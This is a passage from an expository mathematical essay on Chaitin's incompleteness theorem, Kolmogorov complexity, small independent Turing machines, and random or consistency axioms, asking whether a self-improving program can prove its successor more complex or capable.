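Some people have guessed the length of the search program. Baez asked a programmer, Bruce Smith, to estimate it for Peano arithmetic in a reasonable high-level language. Smith thought checking proofs would be the hardest part and would take a few dozen rules, with a few lines of code each. The whole program would then be a few hundred lines, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression, and perhaps much less if someone worked at it. Legg estimated a related bound, m, to be on the order of 1,000. For any complexity above m, the system cannot prove that any particular program predicts all sequences of that complexity.

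Others have built explicit Turing machines. A Turing machine's program is a table that gives, for each state the machine can be in and each symbol it can read, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (Yedidia, 2015) describes a machine with 340,943 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle if ZFC is consistent. A year later, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced a machine with only 7,918 states, which Yedidia had built with some help from him. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this smaller machine runs forever. The machine does run forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent.

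The table of the 7,918-state machine has 15,836 entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol (0 or 1). Each entry needs 13 bits for the next state, since there are 7,919 possibilities including halting, plus one bit for the symbol to write and one for the direction to move. That makes 15 bits per entry and 237,540 bits in all, or about 30 kilobytes.

Much of the table has nothing to do with set theory. Aaronson explains that about 4,000 of the states form an interpreter for a more convenient language. The machine writes a program onto its tape and then interprets it. A companion machine uses the same interpreter to look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This machine has 4,888 states, although the conjecture takes one line to state.

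Since then, programmers have competed to reduce the number of states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* (2026) lists the records. The last column below converts some of them to bits in the same way.

| States | Year | Built by | Size of the table in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340,943 | 2015 | Yedidia | 14,319,606 |
| 7,918 | 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | 237,540 |
| 748 | 2016 | O'Rear | 17,952 |
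| 432 | 2025 | Wade | 9,504 |
| 215 | 2026 | Reshetnikov | 4,300 |

Yedidia and Aaronson's machine tests a statement about graphs that Friedman devised. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Friedman has not published a proof that set theory can't settle the statement. The current record machine doesn't rely on Friedman's statement. It searches for a contradiction in an explicit list of proofs, and a computer has checked the argument for it. The machine has 430 table entries of 10 bits each.

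Four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026 halved the number of states. Builders used ChatGPT for two of the machines, and language models wrote the computer-checked proofs for three. According to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), Elliot Glazer's 230-state machine uses a surprisingly small theory instead of the normal axioms of set theory. This theory is consistent if and only if ZFC is, and it seems to need only one pattern for generating axioms. The table has become more than 3,000 times shorter since 2015 while ZFC has stayed the same, so the early figures mostly reflected how the programmers approached the task.

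According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a machine from November 2026 with only 192 states halts if and only if New Foundations, a set theory weaker than ZFC, is inconsistent. Because New Foundations is weaker, the machine does not hold the record for ZFC. But New Foundations is stronger than Peano arithmetic, so if New Foundations is consistent, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the machine runs forever. The machine's table takes 3,840 bits.

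All these figures are upper bounds on the size of e, the smallest program that runs forever but that T cannot prove runs forever. They do not yet bound L_T, because of the gap in Raatikainen's argument. ZFC may be able to prove a good deal about what a machine would leave on its tape if it ever found a contradiction. An upper bound on L_T needs a machine like d, which would be longer because it also has to refer to its own table and copy a string out of a theorem. It would probably not be longer by a large factor, since most of the listing and checking of proofs is the same. Chaitin's 2,359 bits plus the length of the axioms does bound L_T itself, but for programs written in LISP.

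Researchers have determined what every five-state machine does on a blank tape, and the proof uses only methods available in set theory. So the smallest machine whose behavior set theory cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki cites a conjecture by Aaronson that 20 states are enough for such a machine. The table of a 20-state machine takes only 280 bits.

### The limit and ordinary software

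The record machine's table takes up 4,300 bits, or about 540 bytes, as much as a short paragraph of plain text. Baez's example of a small program, a 2009 program that produces an animated video of an alien planet, takes up slightly less than 4 kilobytes, about seven times as much as the table. Ordinary applications often take up tens of megabytes.

These lengths are measured in different languages, which matters for the smaller programs. Baez's video relies on an operating system and graphics drivers, and a Turing machine would need an interpreter several times larger than 4,300 bits to run it. But an interpreter adds a fixed number of bits, so it makes little difference to a comparison with tens of megabytes.

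A more serious difficulty is that a file's size is only an upper bound on its complexity. The full video would fill a far larger file than the program that generates it, but it is at most slightly more complex than that program. A large application could likewise have a short description that nobody has found. This is unlikely if the application contains millions of lines of handwritten code or a large store of measurements from the world. But even if the application's complexity is above L_T, T cannot prove that it is.

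Premise 4 is therefore probably wrong about any realistic predecessor, since L_T is likely to be a few thousand bits and K(p) could be millions. The argument against certification still holds, though, because its last step needs only an upper bound on L_T. If p contains T in a form that a short program can extract, then T is at most slightly more complex than p, and by Chaitin's bound L_T is at most slightly larger than K(p). Any number well above K(p) is then also above L_T.

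The correction changes where the limit falls in a series of self-improving programs. With a limit of a few thousand bits, almost any program large enough to be useful starts out above it, and T could not prove that p itself has a complexity of even 100,000 bits. The limit would stay the same however large the successors became, as long as they kept T. If L_T were instead about the size of p, one might imagine programs growing more complex, with a certificate at each step, until they reached the limit.

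## Trying to prove that a successor is more complex

A claim about the complexity of q can compare K(q) with a specific number, as in "K(q) is greater than 50,000", or with the complexity of p, as in "K(q) is greater than K(p)". Chaitin's theorem applies directly only to the first kind. A proof that q is more complex than p might not state how complex either one is, so applying the theorem to it takes three short derivations.

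The examples assume that L_T is 10,000. This is probably high for an ordinary language, since the limit on typical Turing machines is often no more than a few thousand, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

### Derivation 1: the size of the increase

Suppose T proves that K(q) exceeds K(p) by more than m bits. T also proves that K(p) is at least 0, because no program has a negative length. T therefore proves that K(q) is greater than m, so m is less than L_T by the definition of the limit constant.

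With a limit of 10,000, T cannot prove for any p and q that K(q) exceeds K(p) by more than 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes). If T can prove a lower bound on K(p), the maximum falls by that amount. For example, if T proves that K(p) is at least 4,000, it cannot also prove an increase of more than 6,000, since together these would imply that K(q) is greater than 10,000.

The obvious way to prove even a small increase is to find a number n such that K(p) is at most n and K(q) is greater than n. T can prove that K(p) is at most n by running an n-bit program that prints p. But it can prove that K(q) is greater than n only if n is below 10,000, so this method works only when K(p) is below 10,000. If the predecessor's complexity is five million bits, no suitable n exists, and T would need a proof that compares the two programs without using such a number.

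Such proofs exist in some languages. For example, we can define a new language from an ordinary one. A program that begins with 0 runs the rest of its bits as a program in the old language and adds a 0 to the end of the output. A program that begins with 10 does the same but adds a 1. No other program prints anything. In the new language, a string ending in 1 is exactly one bit more complex than the string that differs from it only in the last digit. T can prove this for every such pair, including pairs whose complexity is in the millions. So a predecessor ending in 0 could change its last digit to 1 and prove that the result is more complex, but the increase is only one bit and comes entirely from the choice of language.

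### Derivation 2: repeated increases

Suppose p₀ has a successor p₁, which has a successor p₂, and so on up to pₖ, and the same system T proves that each new program is strictly more complex than the one before. Complexities are whole numbers, so each step adds at least one bit. T can therefore combine the k proofs to prove that K(pₖ) is at least k, that is, greater than k − 1. By Chaitin's theorem, k − 1 is less than L_T, so k is at most L_T.

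With a limit of 10,000, there can be at most 10,000 such steps in a row. If each certificate had to show an increase of at least 100 bits, there could be at most 100 steps, and at 1,000 bits per step there could be at most ten. The last program's proof search would run forever, so the program could not determine that it was the last.

The count applies only to an unbroken run of certificates. If p₅₀ replaces itself with p₅₁ based on test evidence, p₅₁ may be simpler than p₅₀, so the proofs before and after that step can't be combined into a lower bound on the final program's complexity.

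### Derivation 3: the predecessor's own complexity

Suppose p contains the axioms of T and a proof search, stored where a fixed routine can find them, and suppose T is sound for statements that compare two complexities. Let r be the shortest program that prints p, so that r is K(p) bits long. Now build a larger program R that contains r and works like this:

```
run r to obtain the text of p
use the axioms and proof search in p to list the theorems of T
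at the first theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than K(p) + c":
    print x and halt
```

Apart from r, the program R consists of some fixed instructions and the number c. The instructions have the same length for every p, and c takes only about 2 log₂ c bits to write, so we can choose c large enough that R is at most K(p) + c bits long. If T proved K(q) > K(p) + c for some q, then R would find a theorem K(x) > K(p) + c, for some string x, and print x. K(x) would then be at most K(p) + c because R prints x, but the theorem would be true because T is sound. This is a contradiction, so T proves no such theorem.

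The constant c depends on the programming language but not on p, q or T. If programs store T in different places, R must also include T's position, which takes 27 bits for a ten-megabyte file. Chaitin's 1974 bound on L_T follows from the same argument, with the axioms in place of p.

This derivation needs T to be sound, whereas the first two need only consistency. A finite computation can refute a false lower bound on K(x), but in general it cannot refute a false claim that q is more complex than p. Refuting that claim would require a lower bound on K(p), and T may be unable to prove a suitable one if K(p) is above L_T. A consistent T could therefore prove a false comparison.

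Measuring the complexity of q's behaviour instead of its text would not help. Suppose q lists a set of strings, and let the set's complexity be the length of the shortest program that lists it. This is at most K(q) plus a constant, because a program can list the set by reconstructing q and running it. If T proved that the set's complexity is greater than n, it would also prove that K(q) is greater than n minus a constant. Chaitin's 1974 paper uses this step to extend the theorem from strings to sets.

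### What a closed program can print

If p is a closed program, with no outside input, it loses almost nothing by being unable to prove these claims, because any claim of a large increase in complexity is false.

Suppose p is closed, prints q and halts. By the bound McCabe cited, K(q) is then at most K(p) + a, where a is the length of an instruction to run whatever the shortest program for p prints. T can prove this in each case without knowing either complexity, because the record of p's run shows that p prints q. T can therefore disprove any claim by p that K(q) exceeds K(p) by more than a bits.

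It doesn't matter how long p runs or how elaborate its computation is. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints the winner. The winner may look intricate, but its complexity is at most that of the program that defines the tournament, plus the constant. Finzi and colleagues give the real example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural networks are large, but the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. If the random choices in training came from a short seed and the run were otherwise deterministic, the final network's complexity would be at most about that of the rules, the algorithm and the seed combined.

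Selecting one output from many can add complexity. If p prints a million candidates and someone outside the program picks one, a description of the chosen candidate has to include its position in the list, which takes up to 39 bits in the code used earlier for writing a number inside a program. Similarly, *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that a planet can be much more complex than the universe that contains it, because a description of the planet has to include its location.

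Complexity can grow only slowly over a long line of closed programs, because a description of the nth program needs only the first program, the number n and an instruction to run each program in turn. The constant a therefore does not add up over the generations. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving line grows no faster than the logarithm of n. After a million generations, n takes 39 bits, so the final program is more complex than the first by at most 39 bits plus a constant.

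A closed line therefore cannot have a long run of strict increases. After k increases in a row, the last program would be at least k bits more complex than the first. If the instruction to run each program in turn takes 1,000 bits, then k is at most 1,000 plus the length of the code for k, which gives a maximum of 1,019. This limit is much lower than the 10,000 steps that the second derivation allows, and it applies whether or not anyone can prove the increases.

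Small increases in complexity happen, as with de Blanc's machine that numbers its copies, and T may be unable to prove which step produces one. T also cannot prove that K(q) is greater than 10,000, even if p was already far more complex than that and q has kept everything in p. But proving this would not show that q is more complex than p, and T cannot prove that K(p) is greater than 10,000 either.

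### When the unprovable claim is true

A large increase is possible only if q contains data that p did not have. Suppose p receives the results of 20,000 coin tosses and stores them at a marked place in q. By the earlier count of short programs, the odds are more than a million to one that this record has complexity at least 19,980. A short program can copy the record out of q, so K(q) is almost certainly well above 10,000. Since the tosses are independent of p, q is also almost certainly close to 20,000 bits more complex than p. T can prove neither claim unless p adds one of them to T as an axiom.

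Measurements can have the same effect as coin tosses. McCabe remarked in 2008 that the input to any real device is hugely complex, so the bound on closed programs hardly matters in practice. A program that reads a gigabyte of sensor data and saves it in its successor has probably made the successor far more complex, but it cannot prove this.

Most of what p cannot certify is that the data are hard to compress. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that changes made according to a criterion of quality add no more complexity than it takes to state the criterion, and that purposeless random changes increase complexity fastest. This suggests that p does not need the missing certificate to improve, though that depends on whether better programs have to be more complex.

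The data may also only look random. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short seed into a long sequence. If the generator is good, no feasible test can distinguish that sequence from coin tosses. If p fills q with a million bits from a generator with a 1,000-bit seed, the file's complexity grows by at most slightly more than 1,000 bits plus the length of the generator, though it appears to grow by a million. So even when a large increase looks obvious, someone who sees only the two files cannot rule out that a short program produced the added data.

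### Upper bounds

T can prove any true upper bound on K(q) from the record of one run, but it usually cannot prove that q is simpler than p. Proving that K(q) is less than K(p) means proving that K(p) is greater than K(q), so the first derivation applies with p and q exchanged. Even if p is a ten-megabyte file, T cannot prove that q is simpler by more than 10,000 bits, because it cannot rule out that p has a short description nobody has found. A program that rewrites itself to be simpler could therefore prove that its successor is small, but not that the successor has much lower complexity than the original.

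### Complexity with a time limit

Lower bounds become provable if we count only programs that finish within a fixed time. The time-limited complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts within t steps. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Kolmogorov mentioned this measure in his first paper on complexity.

Kᵗ(x) can be calculated by running every program for t steps, shortest first, until one prints x and halts. (The value is defined as infinite if no program prints x within t steps, which happens only when t is less than the time needed to write x out.) To prove that Kᵗ(x) is greater than n, we can run all programs of n bits or fewer for t steps and record that none has printed x and halted. This record is finite, so it can serve as a proof in T, whatever n is. T can calculate Kᵗ(p) and Kᵗ(q) this way and prove which is larger.

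Chaitin's argument doesn't apply to Kᵗ because it ignores running time. Suppose t is a million steps and T proves that Kᵗ(x) is greater than 1,000,000. A search program of little more than 10,000 bits can still find a proof of this form and print the string it is about. This is not a contradiction if the program takes more than a million steps, because Kᵗ only counts programs that finish within t steps.

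Kᵗ(x) eventually falls to K(x) as t increases, but *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) notes that we cannot bound the step at which it does. So even if Kᵗ(q) is large, a much shorter but slower program might print q.

A closed program can also provably increase time-limited complexity without outside data by running a long computation. If p takes a billion steps to print q, the short description "run p" is too slow to count when t is a million, so Kᵗ(q) may be much larger than Kᵗ(p). A fast pseudorandom generator cannot produce such an increase. Finzi and colleagues point out that its output has low complexity even with a time limit, because the generator and seed are short and the program runs quickly. Partly for this reason, they propose other measures of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

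Time-limited complexity depends more on the programming language than ordinary complexity does. *Algorithmic statistics* shows that, for a suitably chosen language, translating programs into it from any other adds at most a constant number of bits but may increase the running time from t to some polynomial in t. A certificate would therefore have to specify the language and the time limit, and another reasonable choice of either might give a different answer.

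### The cost of running every program

In practice, there are too many programs to run them all, even short ones. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The table assumes that each program runs for at most a million steps, on a computer that runs 10¹⁸ steps per second, which is roughly how many arithmetic operations the largest supercomputers perform per second.

| Longest program in bits | Number of programs | Time to run them all |
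|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 seconds |
| 60 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 27 days |
| 80 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 77,000 years |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 80 billion years |

The last figure is nearly six times the age of the universe, and each additional bit doubles it. A time limit of a thousand steps would reduce it to 80 million years. For a successor whose time-limited complexity is in the thousands of bits, a proof of the exact value exists in T, but nobody could produce that proof by this method.

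Without a time limit, more computing power would not be enough even for 100 bits. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* tracks the largest output that programs of each length can produce in a very compact language. One 36-bit program halts with an output of more than 10⁷⁷ bits, which no computer could write out, so people have to prove what it does. They know the largest output exactly or nearly exactly for lengths up to 41 bits, and have only lower bounds from 42 bits on. Whether one 74-bit program halts is a hard open problem. A limit of a million steps would avoid these difficulties, because one could stop any program that reached it.

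Exhaustive search is not quite the best method for time-limited complexity. *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems* (Hirahara, Ilango and Williams, 2023) proves that for strings of any given length, a circuit of size 2 to the power 4e/5 times a polynomial in t can find a program of up to e bits, if one exists. For 100 bits, the first factor is 2⁸⁰, about two million times smaller than the number of programs. The polynomial could cancel most of this saving, since a factor of t² instead of t would make the circuit another million times larger. The result also covers only the size of the finished circuit, not the work needed to design it.

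Mazor and Pass (2024) reach a similar bound in *The Non-Uniform Perebor Conjecture for Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Is False* (*perebor* is Russian for exhaustive search). They also show that black-box methods, which use the programming language only to run programs, need circuits of size at least about 2^(n/2) for strings of n bits. That would be about 10¹⁵ at 100 bits, which is feasible, but about 10¹⁵⁰ at 1,000 bits.

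A method that looks inside the programs might do better, but a predecessor that could quickly calculate the time-limited complexity of most strings could probably also break the encryption in common use. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that in 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass linked the difficulty of this calculation to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions.

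## Raising the limit with random bits or new axioms

So far p has used only one formal system, T, which has one limit constant. It could instead take outside input, such as coin tosses or new axioms, and search for certificates in a larger system.

### A megabyte of noise

Suppose p records eight million coin tosses as a string x and adds x to its own text as a comment, producing q. The comment takes up a megabyte and doesn't change what the program does.

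Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are shorter than n − c bits, so the fraction of n-bit strings with complexity below n − c is less than 2⁻ᶜ. With n = 8,000,000 and c = 30, fewer than one string in a billion has complexity below 7,999,970. K(q) is therefore almost certainly close to eight million or higher.

T has a limit of 10,000, so it cannot prove that K(x) is at least 7,999,970, just as it could not prove the corresponding statement for the record of 20,000 tosses. The predecessor can get around the limit by adopting the statement as an axiom. The enlarged system, T′, then proves it in one line, so the limit constant of T′ is at least 7,999,970. By Chaitin's bound, the constant can't be much higher, because describing T′ takes only about eight million bits more than describing T.

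This works for a predecessor of any size. If p is a file of 80 million bits, it can toss 81 million coins. T′ then proves that K(p) is at most slightly more than 80 million by running a program that contains p. It also proves that K(q) is close to 81 million or higher. T′ therefore proves that q is more complex than p by almost a million bits, although q does exactly what p does.

The coin tosses have to be really random, as the computer scientist Richard Lipton stresses in a blog post on such axioms. If x came from a pseudorandom generator, the axiom would be false, and T′ would be inconsistent because the record of the generator's run disproves the axiom.

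### What random axioms can prove

In the post *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness*, Lipton (2011) asked whether such axioms could prove anything interesting, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Lipton's version has an axiom for every length n and lets the number of bits given up grow as 2 log₂ n + C. The chances of error over the infinitely many axioms then add up to less than 2/2^C, which is below one in a million when C is 21. Lipton also reported that the mathematician Cristian Calude thought the axioms would prove only that certain strings are random.

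Alexander Shen, who had raised the idea in a 2006 conference abstract, proved in the comments that the answer is essentially no. He wrote up the proof in *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (2011) and developed it further with Bienvenu and other colleagues. According to the LessWrong post *Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness*, Harvey Friedman also showed in the comments that most true statements still can't be proved this way.

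Bienvenu and colleagues begin with a "capital" ε, the largest probability of error one will accept. Suppose the system has proved that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a certain property, which need not involve complexity. One may then draw a member at random, adopt the axiom that it has the property, and subtract δ from the capital. This can continue until the capital runs out. With a capital of one in a million, p could add about a thousand axioms like the one above, since δ is less than one in a billion for each.

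Bienvenu and colleagues first prove that if the original axioms are true, the probability that the final system contains any false statement is at most ε. They work backwards from the last draw. Adding up the error probabilities of the draws doesn't quite prove the theorem, because the outcome of one draw can determine which axioms come next. If a draw adds a false axiom with probability at most τ, and the chance of error afterwards is at most ε − τ, the total chance is at most τ + (1 − τ)(ε − τ), which is no more than ε.

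The second result limits what the procedure can prove. For any statement φ chosen before the coin tosses, if the procedure proves φ with probability greater than ε, then the original system already proves φ.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible records, and T proves that at most 10 of them are compressible. Suppose also that for each of 11 records, T could prove φ if it had the axiom "this record is incompressible". T can combine the 11 proofs into one proof that φ holds if at least one of the 11 records is incompressible. T also proves that at least one of them is, since at most 10 are compressible, so T proves φ without any random axiom. Therefore, if T does not prove φ, at most 10 of the 1,000 records can lead to a proof of it, and the chance of drawing one of them is at most 1 percent, the same as the tolerated chance of error.

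Chaitin's theorem is compatible with this because random axioms prove different new statements for each outcome of the tosses. The procedure is likely to prove "K(x) is greater than 10,000" for some string x, but before the tosses nobody can name a string for which it is likely to do so, unless T already proves the statement for that string.

The order therefore matters for certification. If p writes q first and then tosses coins to try to prove that q gives the same answers as p on every input, the coins almost certainly won't help, because either T already contains a certificate or the chance of getting one is at most ε.

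### Shorter proofs

Random axioms can still save work. Suppose p and q each evaluate a polynomial in 100 variables, with no variable raised to a power above 1, and q uses a much shorter formula. T could prove that the two formulas always agree by checking every combination of 0s and 1s for the variables, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. There may be a better proof, but no general shortcut is obvious.

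With random axioms, one evaluation is enough. T can prove that if two such polynomials differ, they agree on at most a fraction 100/N of all inputs, where N is the number of values each variable can take in a suitable finite number system. So p can draw a random input and adopt the axiom that if the formulas agree on that input, they agree everywhere. If N is about 10¹⁸, the probability that this axiom is false is at most about 1 in 10¹⁶. If the formulas then agree on that input, p has its certificate. As the conservation result requires, T could already prove the same fact, but perhaps only by a proof too long to write down.

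Bienvenu and colleagues use the same trick to show that the savings are probably large in general. Their conservation proof converts a random proof into an ordinary one by joining the ordinary proofs for many different outcomes, so the ordinary proof can be exponentially longer. If a better conversion always kept the length within a polynomial of the original, the classes NP and PSPACE would be equal. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Few researchers expect the two to be equal.

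The proof starts from a known protocol for a PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula with many alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers is true. A prover with unlimited computing power convinces a checker that the formula is true by answering random questions about polynomials. Each random question becomes a random axiom, so every true formula has a short proof that uses random axioms. If every true formula also had a short ordinary proof, the problem would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE.

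This helps a program that has limited time to search for certificates. But it has little to do with L_T, since random axioms about polynomials, which don't involve complexity, give the same benefit.

### What the full table of complexities would prove

Random axioms are weak because of how one gets them, but complexity statements can be very strong. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that adding every true statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n" to Peano arithmetic would let it prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts".

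The proof uses time-limited complexity, which falls to K(x) as the time limit grows. For each N, let B be the smallest time limit at which the two are equal for all strings of up to N bits. Nobody can compute B in general, but someone with the full table of complexities for these strings can, by running all short programs side by side until every string's time-limited complexity matches the table.

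Suppose a program r halts after more than B steps. We can use its step count and N to compute the complexity of every N-bit string, and so find one with complexity at least N. Together, r, N and some fixed instructions describe that string, so r cannot be much shorter than N bits. Any program shorter than N bits by a sufficient margin, roughly the logarithm of N, must therefore halt within B steps or never halt. If such a program is still running after B steps, that proves it never halts. A table that gives only a lower bound of at least half the true complexity for each string would also be enough.

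For each n, the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, whose complexity is at least n can replace the table. Every earlier n-bit string has a program shorter than n bits, and we can wait until all those programs have printed their strings. The time this takes bounds the running time of every halting program of up to n − c bits, for some constant c. A single axiom about this string is therefore enough to determine which programs of up to n − c bits halt.

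The chance of hitting this string with n coin tosses is 2⁻ⁿ, and nobody could recognise it if it came up. Most other complex strings are far less useful. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, for any statement φ that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove, one can choose all but a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the strings of every length and add correct complexity axioms for them without making φ provable. If the axioms about the special strings understate their complexity by a large enough multiple of log n, they no longer prove every true statement that a program never halts.

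The megabyte of random bits raised the limit from 10,000 bits to almost eight million, but it almost certainly settled no question that anyone had already asked. An axiom about the right string of eight million bits would have settled, for almost every program up to that length, whether it halts.

### Learning axioms from observation

Perhaps a program could learn useful axioms by studying the world. An informal online sketch takes Chaitin's comparison of axioms to pounds almost literally. An agent starts with a 10-kilogram program and gathers 10 kilograms of knowledge by observation. With 20 kilograms in all, it can prove general theorems about how a 12-kilogram agent will behave. It concludes that the heavier agent is trustworthy, hands over its data, and shuts down. The new agent learns from the data more efficiently and repeats the process.

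The sketch uses weight, meaning complexity, to measure what a system can prove, but Raatikainen's examples had already undermined that measure. Storing ten kilograms of sensor readings as a number adds no more proving power than any other abbreviation. A theorem about a 12-kilogram agent also doesn't need 12 kilograms of axioms unless it is about the agent's complexity.

A more useful measure is how many programs a system can prove never halt. Chaitin defined a number, usually written Ω, that holds this information in as few bits as possible. Ω is the probability that a program halts if its bits come from coin tosses (in a language where each program marks its own end). Someone who knew the first n bits of Ω could run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that had halted reached the number given by those bits. Any program of n bits or fewer that was still running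 would never halt, because its halting would push the total above Ω.

One reply to the sketch is that ordinary observation can't supply these bits. Running programs and watching some of them halt gives ever better lower bounds on Ω, but never an upper bound, because an upper bound would show that certain programs never halt, and no finite run can show that. If the world is computable, no process of observation can even eventually list every program that never halts. If one did, we could decide whether any program r halts by running r alongside the process until r either halted or appeared on the list, and Turing proved that no method can decide this for every program.

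The sketch's defender answers that an agent can learn as people do, without proof. It's reasonable to believe that a program will never halt if it has run for a very long time and seems to be in an endless loop, and to have more confidence in a set of axioms if it has produced no contradiction so far. But short programs can run for an extremely long time before they halt. The 36-bit program whose output exceeds 10⁷⁷ bits would still be running at the end of any test anyone could carry out. This kind of confidence is based on test evidence, so a proof that uses such a belief as an axiom is only as reliable as that evidence.

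Another objection is that the change of program is unnecessary, because an agent that trusts its new knowledge enough to derive theorems from it has already become a 20-kilogram agent. The defender replies that the 12-kilogram agent is still worth building, because its program compresses data better and so needs fewer observations to reach correct conclusions. That may be right, but then the successor's improvement is that it learns faster, and certifying this would not require the agent to prove anything about its successor's weight.

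### Whether any physical process could help

The reply about halting facts assumes that the world, or at least observation, is computable. Gödel thought mathematicians might not be limited in this way. In 1961 he wrote that new axioms "again and again become evident" and suggested that a machine could not imitate this.

Gödel's theorem shows that no program can list axioms that settle every statement of arithmetic without contradiction. It leaves open whether some other process could produce them, a possibility that *Forbidden Information* (Levin, 2013) tries to rule out. Some tasks that are impossible for a deterministic program are easy with random choices. For example, no short program can print a long string that resists compression to half its length, but coin tosses almost always produce one. Levin also describes an artificial formal system that no program can complete, although choosing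 at random from a list of pairs of axioms completes it with 99 percent probability.

Levin proves that a program that tosses coins answers all n-bit questions of arithmetic consistently with a probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a comparatively small factor. The proof measures the information that strings a and b share as K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Any consistent set of answers to all n-bit questions, even one with false answers, shares almost n bits of information with the opening bits of a sequence such as Ω. Computation doesn't increase the information shared with a fixed target, and coin tosses supply k bits of it with a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ.

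A commenter asked Lipton whether an earlier version of this paper had covered random axioms, and Lipton replied that it was related but not the same. Levin's theorem is about settling every question of a given length, while Shen's is about proving one statement chosen in advance.

Levin proposes the Independence Postulate to cover processes other than computation and coin tosses. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions can locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Then X and Y share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, for a small constant c. For example, all mathematical publications together would contain little information about the sequence of all true statements of arithmetic. Levin reasons that complicated processes seem to reduce to simpler deterministic or random ones, and neither kind creates information about a target. An exception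 would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation.

Levin does not claim to have ruled out such a process. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, which is also "an unprovable postulate, supported by proven arguments". The evidence is reasonably good, since nobody has found a physical source of mathematical answers that can't be explained. But the postulate limits only the total amount of information. If 1,000 bits define Ω and 500 bits locate a particular library, the library may contain up to 1,500 bits of information about Ω, plus the constant. That could be enough for a few valuable axioms, but not an endless supply.

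### Adding consistency as an axiom

The best-known new axiom is the statement that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this statement, so adding it makes a stronger system. The new system cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add that as another axiom. *Ordinal Logics and Gödel Sentences* (2005) describes how to continue with the closely related sentences that Gödel constructed. After infinitely many steps, one combines all the axioms and starts again.

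Unlike random axioms, these axioms can be used to prove statements that people had already asked about. T with the added axiom proves that a search for contradictions in T runs forever. It also proves that whenever T proves a program never does a certain thing, the program never does it, for the same reason that a consistent T proves only true lower bounds on complexity. A predecessor with the stronger system could therefore certify that a successor relying on T will never accept a proof that, for example, a piece of software never deletes a file when in fact it does.

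However, the successor has one fewer axiom than its predecessor. If p started with k consistency axioms stacked on T, it could pass on k − 1 of them, and none would be left after k generations. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve successors much like themselves, and find that Löb's theorem creates a Gödelian difficulty for the most straightforward formal model.

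Stronger axioms of the same type let a system prove more. A system is 1-consistent if it never proves that a program halts when the program in fact runs forever. As *Gödel Incompleteness Revisited* explains, adding the 1-consistency of a strong set theory to a system of arithmetic amounts to accepting everything the set theory proves of the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where a computer can check the condition for any given x and y. "This program halts on every input" has that form. So p could keep using a simple system and still rely on a stronger theory's proofs that a successor halts on every input.

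These axioms hardly raise the limit on complexity. A program can construct the consistency statement from a description of T, so the enlarged system takes only a fixed number of extra bits to describe. Repeating the step a million times adds at most the 39 bits needed to write the number of repetitions, plus a constant, and Chaitin's upper bound rises by the same amount. Ibuka and colleagues showed that whether the limit itself rises at all can depend on the programming language. A million consistency axioms can therefore increase provable complexity far less than one megabyte of coin tosses can, though they prove much more that p could use.

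The same reasoning applies to any fixed rule for adding axioms without outside input. A program can follow the rule and list every axiom that p will ever adopt. If all these axioms are consistent, they form a single formal system, which has its own limit constant from the start. Changing systems therefore doesn't free p from Chaitin's theorem unless the new axioms contain information that neither p nor its rule had.

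Someone also has to decide that the new axioms are true. A proof of T's consistency in a stronger system is convincing only to someone who trusts that system, and a long search that finds no contradiction is only test evidence. Checking that an axiom is consistent with T is not enough either, as the axiom "T is inconsistent" showed.

Even the description of the axioms can hide an assumption. Let r be any program that in fact runs forever, and let U be the system that contains the axioms of T and, if r halts after t steps, the extra axiom 0 = t. A computer can check whether "0 = t" is an axiom by running r for t steps. Since r never halts, U has the same axioms as T. But "U is consistent" implies that r never halts, which T may be unable to prove. Anyone who accepts "U is consistent" as a new axiom because U has the same axioms as T has already assumed that r runs forever.

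## Abilities that cannot be proved without proving complexity

Premise 2 of the argument against certification is that a proof that q is substantially better yields a proof that q is substantially more complex. This is true for some abilities. They come in levels, numbered n, and a program can reach level n only if its complexity is at least about n.

### The general pattern

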